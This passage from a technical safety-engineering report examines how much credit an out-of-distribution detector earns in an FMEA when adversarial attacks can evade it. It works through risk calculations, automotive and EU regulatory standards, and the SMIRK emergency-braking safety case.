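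Researchers ran all the attacks in this section, so none is a case of a criminal or saboteur getting past a detector in the field. Only the Clarifai trial involved a system in commercial use. *"Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients"* (Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues, 2022) argues that people who attack machine-learning systems in practice rarely use the methods that dominate research, because simpler ones work.

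If they are right, a defender should worry less about white-box attacks, but not necessarily less about evasion in general. The Square attack defeated several query-sequence detectors without computing gradients, and an attacker can also submit unaltered images until one passes. These simple attacks are a reason to test detectors against random search and selected inputs, which a fixed set of benchmark images does not cover.

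The number of published papers doesn't measure how common attacks are either, because it reflects what researchers work on. A list kept at Waseda University included 2,806 papers on adversarial machine learning for the period from 15 September 2025 to 1 September 2026. A classifier picks the papers automatically, and many are about other problems, such as attacks on chatbots.

The main reply to Apruzzese and colleagues is that few reported attacks do not imply few future ones. Suppose an operator investigates 300 perception failures and finds no attack among them. If attacks cause a fixed share of failures and investigators always recognise them, that share is below 1% with 95% confidence, since

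$$0.99^{300} \approx 0.049$$

If investigators recognise only one attack in ten, the same record is consistent with a share of up to about 10%. They could plausibly miss that many, because an attack that gets past the detector raises no flag and someone may remove the patch before anyone looks for it. Neither figure covers future attacks, which may become more common if the system becomes a more valuable target or someone publishes a tool that automates the attack.

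The two sides are partly arguing about different quantities. The number of attacks that get through is the number of attempts multiplied by the detector's miss rate on those attempts. Field reports are evidence about the number of attempts, and an analyst can reasonably use them, with the caution above, to rate how likely an attack is. They contain almost no information about the miss rate, because they can't show how well a detector resists evasion if nobody has tried to evade it. The only evidence about the miss rate comes from adaptive tests, including those that use no more access than a real attacker would have.

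## How much detection credit a safety analysis can keep

*RGB cameras failures and their effects in autonomous driving applications* (2020) describes the four steps of failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA). Analysts list the ways a system can fail, work out the causes and effects of each failure, rank the failures by risk, and act on the highest risks.

Many versions give each failure three ratings from 1 to 10, with 10 the worst. Severity rates the harm, occurrence rates how often the failure arises, and detection rates how likely it is to go unnoticed. A detection rating of 10 therefore means that nobody is likely to catch the failure in time. Multiplying the ratings gives the risk priority number:

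$$\text{RPN} = \text{severity} \times \text{occurrence} \times \text{detection}$$

In an FMEA, detection credit is the amount by which a detector lowers the detection rating. The credit for a given miss rate depends on the scale. *Towards Quality Management of Machine Learning Systems for Medical Applications* (2022) uses a strict scale, with the worst rating, 10, when more than 20% of failures would go undetected and the best when fewer than 1 in 10,000 would. *FMEA Based Risk Assessment of Component Failure Modes in Industrial Radiography* (2016) gives a 2 for catching 76% to 85% of failures and a 10 only for catching 5% or less. A detector that misses 22% of failures would get a 2 on the radiography scale and a 10 on the medical one.

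The medical paper also acknowledges that these ratings are subjective, because reliable data are often missing. In its example of software that looks for lesions in PET/CT scans, a wrong result gets a severity rating of 8 and a detection rating of 10.

### The assumption behind the credit

Suppose a network errs on 5% of inputs and its detector misses 10% of those errors. The share of inputs that end in an unnoticed error is

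$$\Pr(\text{error}) \times \Pr(\text{miss} \mid \text{error}) = 0.05 \times 0.10 = 0.5\%$$

This calculation assumes that failures arise without regard to the detector, so that the 10% measured in a test also holds in use. This assumption is reasonable for novel inputs if the test resembles the conditions of use.

An attacker who optimises against both the network and the detector looks for inputs that cause an error and also pass the detector. The share of unnoticed errors is then the attack's success rate, not the product of the two test rates. Carlini and Wagner's attack got past the dropout detector 98% of the time. If an attacker with that success rate submits 1,000 images, about 980 end in an unnoticed error, whereas the product of the test rates would give five.

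### Mixing novel and adversarial failures

An analyst might try to save the calculation by averaging over both kinds of failure. If attacks cause a share $a$ of all failures, and the detector misses 10% of novel failures and 98% of adaptive attacks, the undetected share is

$$u = 0.10\,(1-a) + 0.98\,a$$

| Failures caused by attacks | Failures that go undetected | Undetected failures caused by attacks |
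|---|---|---|
| 0% | 10% | 0% |
| 1% | 10.9% | 9% |
| 10% | 18.8% | 52% |
| 50% | 54% | 91% |

Attacks barely change the average detection rate when they cause 1% of failures, but when they cause 10%, they account for more than half of the undetected failures.

The formula is correct, but an analyst has no stable value of $a$ to put into it, because the share of attacks depends on people's decisions, which change in response to the system. By contrast, past records are a fair guide to the share of novel inputs from a given source, which depends on roads, weather or patients.

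Attacks can increase suddenly. For example, the face recognition service ID.me found more than 80,000 attempts to fool its identity checks in the second half of 2020, according to AI 100-2, a report by the US standards institute NIST (2025). People wore masks or presented deepfakes or pictures of others to claim unemployment benefits from pandemic relief programmes. An estimate of $a$ based on earlier years would not have accounted for those programmes.

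A detector's own records can also leave out the attacks that evade it. NIST describes a case from Apruzzese and colleagues in which a commercial detector of phishing pages passed uncertain inputs to human analysts. Among 4,600 such inputs, the researchers identified 100 adversarial examples, or 2.2%, made by simple means such as cropping and blurring. Because the sample excludes attacks that the system classified confidently, it cannot give the overall share of attacks or the miss rate.

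Attacks also tend to happen close together, because an input that fools one car will often fool every car with the same software. Suppose a fleet has 10,000 failures a year, of which attacks cause 1%, and all 100 attacks happen on the same day. About 27 novel failures also occur that day. The detector misses 98 of the attacks and about three of the novel failures, so 79% of the day's failures go undetected. The yearly average of 10.9% is accurate, but it is far below the rate for that day and slightly above the 10% rate for other days.

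### Separate rows

An FMEA can avoid the average by giving novel inputs and attacks separate rows. Suppose the failure has a severity of 9 and an occurrence rating of 3, and the analyst's scale gives a 3 for missing about 10% of failures and a 10 for missing 98%. These ratings are only illustrative:

| Cause of the failure | Severity | Occurrence | Detection | RPN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novel input | 9 | 3 | 3 | 81 |
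| Adaptive attack | 9 | 3 | 10 | 270 |

If the analysis used a single row and the attack share were 1%, the undetected share would be 10.9%, the detection rating would probably stay at 3, and the RPN would be 81. The row with an RPN of 270 would not appear, so nobody would have to decide how to respond to it.

Separate rows for novel failures and attacks also lead to different actions. More varied training data may reduce novel failures, while defending against an attack may require a second sensor or restrictions on who can submit inputs.

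The RPN is only a ranking aid. Its ratings are ranks, not measured quantities, so the attack row scores 3.3 times as high as the other row even though its miss rate is 9.8 times as high. The attack row uses an occurrence rating of 3 only to make the comparison fair. For a real system, it would be better for the analyst to set that rating by judging how hard the attack is.

Security engineers call that judgement an attack feasibility rating. It usually covers the time, skill, inside knowledge, access and equipment an attack requires. It rates whether someone will manage the attack, which is separate from the detection rating of whether the system will detect the resulting failure.

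### Grounds for credit under attack

In the attack row, a detector can keep some credit in its detection rating only if there is a limit on its miss rate that holds whatever input the attacker chooses. A factor that only makes a successful input harder to find belongs in the feasibility rating.

| Ground | Rating it supports |
|---|---|
| Certified bound | Detection, for changes within the budget |
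| Survived adaptive test | Attack feasibility |
| Added attack cost | Attack feasibility |
| Secrecy | Attack feasibility, until the secret is out |
| Independent sensor | Detection, if the same action cannot deceive both sensors |

To count toward detection credit, a certified bound must be on the miss rate at the threshold in use, not on the AUROC. The discriminator in ProoD, used alone, catches at least 34.8% of altered flower photographs, which falls between ratings 6 and 8 on the radiography scale. A rating of 7 would lower the RPN in the example from 270 to 189. On the medical scale, the detector would still get a 10.

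Even this credit requires a separate reason to believe that the attacker will stay within the budget and start from the kinds of image the bound covers. Such a reason is hard to find for a camera on a public road.

If a skilled team with full access to a detector spends three months trying to evade it with adaptive attacks and fails, that is evidence about the time and skill an attack requires. It does not put an upper bound on the miss rate, because the next attacker may have a better attack.

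This evidence is weaker when the testers are the detector's designers. Tramèr and colleagues showed that all thirteen defences they studied were less robust than claimed, although most had come with adaptive tests. If those thirteen were a random sample, we could be 95% confident that at least 79% of such claims are overstated, since $0.79^{13} \approx 0.05$. The researchers chose the defences themselves, so the figure is only a rough guide, but it is a reason to have an independent team do the testing.

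A detector may force an attacker to make larger changes to the input, send more queries or spend more computing time. This extra effort can deter someone with little to gain, but it is often small. The adaptive attacks on query-sequence detectors cost at most $18 in extra queries, and NIST reports that recent attacks using only the system's answers typically need fewer than 1,000 queries.

An attack may also need to be developed only once. If a patch costs $50,000 to develop and 1,000 people print it, each use costs $50 plus printing. The feasibility rating should therefore reflect the cost of the cheapest way to repeat an attack as well as the cost of developing it.

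Keeping the parameters secret forces an attacker to use queries or a substitute model. NIST lists cases in which researchers did this to commercial products. In one, researchers trained a copy of Proofpoint's email protection model and used what they learned to evade the real system. In another, researchers found a universal way to evade Cylance's malware detector. According to NIST, these demonstrations did not lead to attacks in the wild.

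Secrecy can also end suddenly, through a leak or a stolen device, without changing the detector's miss rate. If an analyst has used secrecy to lower the detection rating, that rating is then wrong. A feasibility rating can include secrecy as an assumption and give a second value to use if the secret gets out.

**An independent sensor.** Suppose a printed patch hides a pedestrian from a camera's network 98% of the time, while a radar system that the patch does not affect misses 5% of pedestrians. If the car brakes when either sensor reports a pedestrian, it fails to brake in

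$$0.98 \times 0.05 = 4.9\%$$

of cases. Here multiplying the rates is legitimate, because the attacker's choice of patch has no influence on the radar. If the car instead brakes only when both sensors agree, it fails in

$$1 - 0.02 \times 0.95 = 98.1\%$$

of cases, and the radar gives no protection. The same sensor can thus justify a large credit or none, depending on how the system combines the signals. Braking on either signal also makes it easier to trigger unnecessary braking, since the attacker has to deceive only one sensor.

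A second network that reads the same camera image does not count as an independent sensor, because an attacker can optimise an attack against both at once. Lorenz and colleagues warn that combining detection methods may even enlarge the attack surface.

NIST names three defences that have proved resilient: adversarial training, randomised smoothing and formal verification. All three mainly make the network itself harder to fool and don't involve a detector, so their benefit belongs in the occurrence or feasibility rating. NIST also notes that formal verification scales poorly to large networks.

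### False alarms that an attacker provokes

A detector also gives the system a new way to fail. An attacker can alter an ordinary input so that the detector flags it, and the system then discards a correct output. An FMEA written before the detector existed will have no row for this failure, so the analyst has to add one.

The severity of a provoked false alarm depends on how the system responds to a flag. A car that brakes hard may cause a collision behind it, a hospital system that passes the scan to a doctor loses a few minutes, and a production line that stops loses money. The false alarm rate on ordinary inputs does not predict how often an attacker will provoke false alarms, for the same reason that the ordinary miss rate does not apply to attacks. Hardening a detector against misses alone, as ATOM, GOOD and ProoD do, may not prevent provoked false alarms.

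An attacker who provokes alarms can also reduce the credit in other rows. Suppose a system receives 10,000 images a day, 100 of which lead to failures. The detector flags 90 of these and 5% of the other 9,900 images, for a total of 585 flags. Reviewers can check 600 flags a day, so they see every failure the detector catches.

If an attacker causes another 1,800 false alarms, the reviewers face 2,385 flags and can check only a quarter of them. If they choose at random, they see about 23 of the 100 failures. About 77% of failures are therefore not caught in time, even though the detector's miss rate is still 10%.

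An operator would see such a flood in the daily count of flags, so this version of the attack deserves a fairly good detection rating. If the operator responds by raising the threshold to reduce the number of flags, more real failures will pass, which may be what the attacker wanted. A single provoked alarm that stops one car at a dangerous moment would not stand out in the statistics.

### Where standards and law place hostile inputs

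The car industry divides these causes of failure among several standards. ISO 26262 covers malfunctions, such as a broken component. ISO 21448 covers harm from a system that works as designed but is not good enough, for instance because its camera network fails to recognise an unusual object. *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (Borg, Henriksson and colleagues, 2022), which used ISO 21448 while it was still under development, states that the standard includes reasonably foreseeable misuse but explicitly excludes hostile attacks.

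The process in ISO 21448 is consistent with that exclusion. Engineers test for known hazardous scenarios, search for unknown ones, and estimate how likely the vehicle is to meet those that remain. Such an estimate makes sense for fog or stray animals, but it has no clear meaning for a scenario that an attacker will create because the tests missed it.

ISO/PAS 8800 (*Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence*, 2024) extends ISO 26262 and ISO 21448 to AI components. It applies both to AI that performs a function and to AI that serves as a safety mechanism, so it can cover an OOD detector. Its safety analysis concentrates on insufficiencies and leaves the analysis of hazards and risks to the engineers responsible for the whole vehicle. Automotive IQ's *Understanding ISO/PAS 8800 in Vehicle Safety Systems* reports that the document also stresses cybersecurity measures, but a carmaker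 that follows it still needs to analyze who might attack and how.

That analysis belongs under ISO/SAE 21434, the standard for cybersecurity engineering in road vehicles. Engineers following it identify threats and rate the impact and feasibility of each attack, so the feasibility ratings above fit there. A printed patch may end up being nobody's responsibility, however. The safety team may leave it out because it is an attack, while the security team concentrates on people who break into the car's software. A patch needs no break-in because it reaches the network through the camera, as any other object does.

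Article 15 of the EU AI Act covers both kinds of input. According to the European Commission's *Article 15* page, paragraph 4 requires high-risk systems to be as resilient as possible to errors, faults and inconsistencies, and mentions backup and fail-safe plans. Paragraph 5 requires resilience against unauthorised third parties who exploit a system's vulnerabilities. Where appropriate, providers must take measures to "prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control for" attacks, including adversarial examples. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) similarly distinguishes adversarial causes of changed outputs from non-adversarial ones, such as a shift in the data.

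The fifth paragraph of Article 15 lists detection as one of several measures, and the article sets no limit on the miss rate. A provider could not satisfy the fifth paragraph with good results on unaltered OOD images, because those results relate to the fourth paragraph.

These duties do not apply yet. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses listed in Annex III of the Act, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products covered by the EU laws listed in Annex I. It gives the late arrival of technical standards as one reason. According to the law firm Cooley (2026), the amendments took effect on 27 July 2026. Systems on the market before the relevant date generally come under the rules only if their design later changes significantly.

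Even then, Article 15 will not apply directly to cars. The EU regulation on the type approval of motor vehicles is in Section B of Annex I (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *Annex I*). Only a few articles of the Act apply to products in Section B, and Article 15 is not among them (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026). Instead, the European Commission must take the high-risk requirements into account when it adopts certain detailed rules for vehicles (European Commission, *Article 109*). The July amendments also moved machinery into Section B. Medical devices remain in Section A, so Article 15 will apply directly to those that count as high-risk.

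NIST's AI 100-2 creates no legal duties, but it addresses detectors more directly than the other documents. It cites Carlini and Wagner's work on ten detection methods and Tramèr's theorem, and concludes that detecting adversarial examples is about as challenging as building any other defence. It also notes the case for testing new defences with adaptive attacks. Infosecurity Magazine's *NIST Warns of Significant Limitations in AI/ML Security Mitigations* highlights NIST's further point that adversarial examples may come from the same distribution as the training data. Even an OOD detector that works perfectly would not flag those examples.

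### The SMIRK safety case

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Borg and colleagues published a complete one for SMIRK, an emergency braking system that relies partly on an OOD detector. SMIRK runs only in a simulator, and they warn against using it in a real vehicle. It is designed to operate only on a rural road in clear daylight, at up to 70 km/h, with at most one pedestrian and no other traffic.

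SMIRK decides whether to brake as follows:

1. Radar finds an object that the car will hit in less than four seconds.
2. A neural network checks whether the camera image shows a pedestrian.
3. If it does, an OOD detector checks whether the image resembles the training data.
4. A set of simple rules rejects impossible results, such as a pedestrian in mid-air.
5. If the image passes every check, the car brakes at full power.

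The OOD detector is an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image and then tries to rebuild it. Here it compresses the image by about 97%. It learns to rebuild images like those in its training data, so unfamiliar ones tend to come out worse. If $A(x)$ is the rebuilt image and $N$ the number of values in it, the score is

$$s(x) = \frac{1}{N}\,\|x - A(x)\|_2^2$$

and SMIRK rejects the image if the score exceeds 0.004.

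Borg and colleagues identify two hazards. If SMIRK misses a pedestrian, the risk of death is high, but the driver can still brake. If it brakes for something that is not a pedestrian, which they call ghost braking, the result can also be fatal, and the driver has almost no chance to prevent it. The OOD detector is meant to reduce ghost braking, so the car does not brake for images the detector flags.

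A flag is therefore safe for one hazard and dangerous for the other, and the credit depends on both the hazard and the cause:

| Hazard | Cause | Effect of the OOD detector | Credit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ghost braking | Unfamiliar object mistaken for a pedestrian | A flag prevents the braking | Yes, at the miss rate for such objects |
| Ghost braking | Object designed to pass as a familiar pedestrian | The attacker keeps the score below 0.004 | None |
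| Missed pedestrian | Person unlike those in the training data | A flag stops the car from braking | None, and false alarms add to the hazard |
| Missed pedestrian | Clothing designed to raise the score | A flag stops the car from braking | None, and the attack needs its own row |

The unfamiliar objects in the tests are spheres, cubes, cones and pyramids. They cross the road in 13 planned scenarios, and the test plan repeats each scenario with random changes of up to 10%. If SMIRK passed all 26 runs, and the runs were independent samples of what it would meet, a failure rate of up to 11% would still be consistent with the result at 95% confidence. Real roads have dogs, bins and road signs instead of these simple shapes. Borg and colleagues list among their main lessons that simulated data particularly weaken the validity of such negative examples.

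The third row of the table needs no attacker. The training, test and verification data together contain eight human figures, and someone in a bulky costume or pushing a bicycle might look unfamiliar. Borg and colleagues allow the pedestrian recognition component to miss at most 7% of pedestrians within 50 metres. The model tests that check this limit measure the network that finds pedestrians, without the OOD detector. If that network misses 7% and the OOD detector wrongly rejects 5% of the rest, the whole component misses

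$$0.07 + 0.93 \times 0.05 = 11.7\%$$

The tests of the complete system do include the detector, but they cover only 25 planned pedestrian scenarios and their randomised versions.

SMIRK permanently ignores an object once it has rejected it, which would make the fourth row worse. Suppose an attacker's jacket makes the detector flag each image with a probability of 50%, independently of the others, and the camera takes ten images a second. If SMIRK judged each image separately, it would brake after an average delay of a tenth of a second, or about two metres at 70 km/h. Under the actual policy, a flag on the first image that shows the pedestrian makes SMIRK ignore them from then on, so the car fails to brake half the time.

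The radar gives some protection against deliberate ghost braking, because a picture of a pedestrian beside the road won't trigger braking unless the radar also detects an object in the car's path. This makes the attack harder and may justify a lower feasibility rating. The radar does not protect a pedestrian whom the camera network or the OOD detector rejects, because SMIRK brakes only when all the checks pass.

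This is consistent with the published safety case. Borg and colleagues state that they leave out security because ISO 21448 does, and they give it low priority in the design. Their argument supports some credit for detecting novel objects within SMIRK's narrow conditions. To reuse the detector in a real car with the same rating, an engineer would need new evidence that it detects novel objects on real roads and a separate analysis of deliberate attempts to deceive it.

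### Should OOD detectors answer for attacks at all?

Lorenz and colleagues do not consider defence against adaptive attacks the ultimate goal for OOD detectors, and there is a good case for this view. The detectors were built to recognise unfamiliar inputs, which every deployed system receives. Chen and colleagues even want a robust OOD detector to accept slightly altered in-distribution images.

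Hardening a detector can also make it worse at its main task. Suppose an ordinary detector misses 10% of novel failures and 98% of attacks, while a hardened one misses 20% and 60%. The hardened detector leaves fewer failures undetected only if

$$0.20 + 0.40\,a < 0.10 + 0.88\,a$$

which means that attacks must cause more than 21% of all failures. Where attacks are rare, the ordinary detector is the better choice.

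Hardening is worth even less if the attacker can try again. With three independent attempts, an attacker has a 94% chance of getting at least one input past the hardened detector and is almost certain to get one past the ordinary detector. If one success is enough to cause the failure, the hardened detector is the better choice only when attacks cause more than about 61% of failures.

The opposing view is that the claim "the detector catches 90% of failures" in a safety analysis covers every failure the system will have, including those someone causes on purpose. The people in front of a car are equally at risk whether its network failed because of fog or an adversarial patch. An analyst who grants the credit without restriction is therefore making a claim about attackers, even if the detector's designers never did.

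The two views conflict less than they appear to, because one is about how to compare detectors and the other is about what to claim for a system. A researcher can reasonably rank detectors solely on how well they detect novel inputs. A safety analyst can use that ranking and claim only that the detector catches 90% of failures caused by novel inputs from the tested sources, at the threshold in use. The remaining dispute is whether anyone has to deal with the other failures before the system goes into service. The restricted claim is enough if the security analysis covers hostile inputs to the camera or scanner. Otherwise, no part of the safety argument addresses that hazard.
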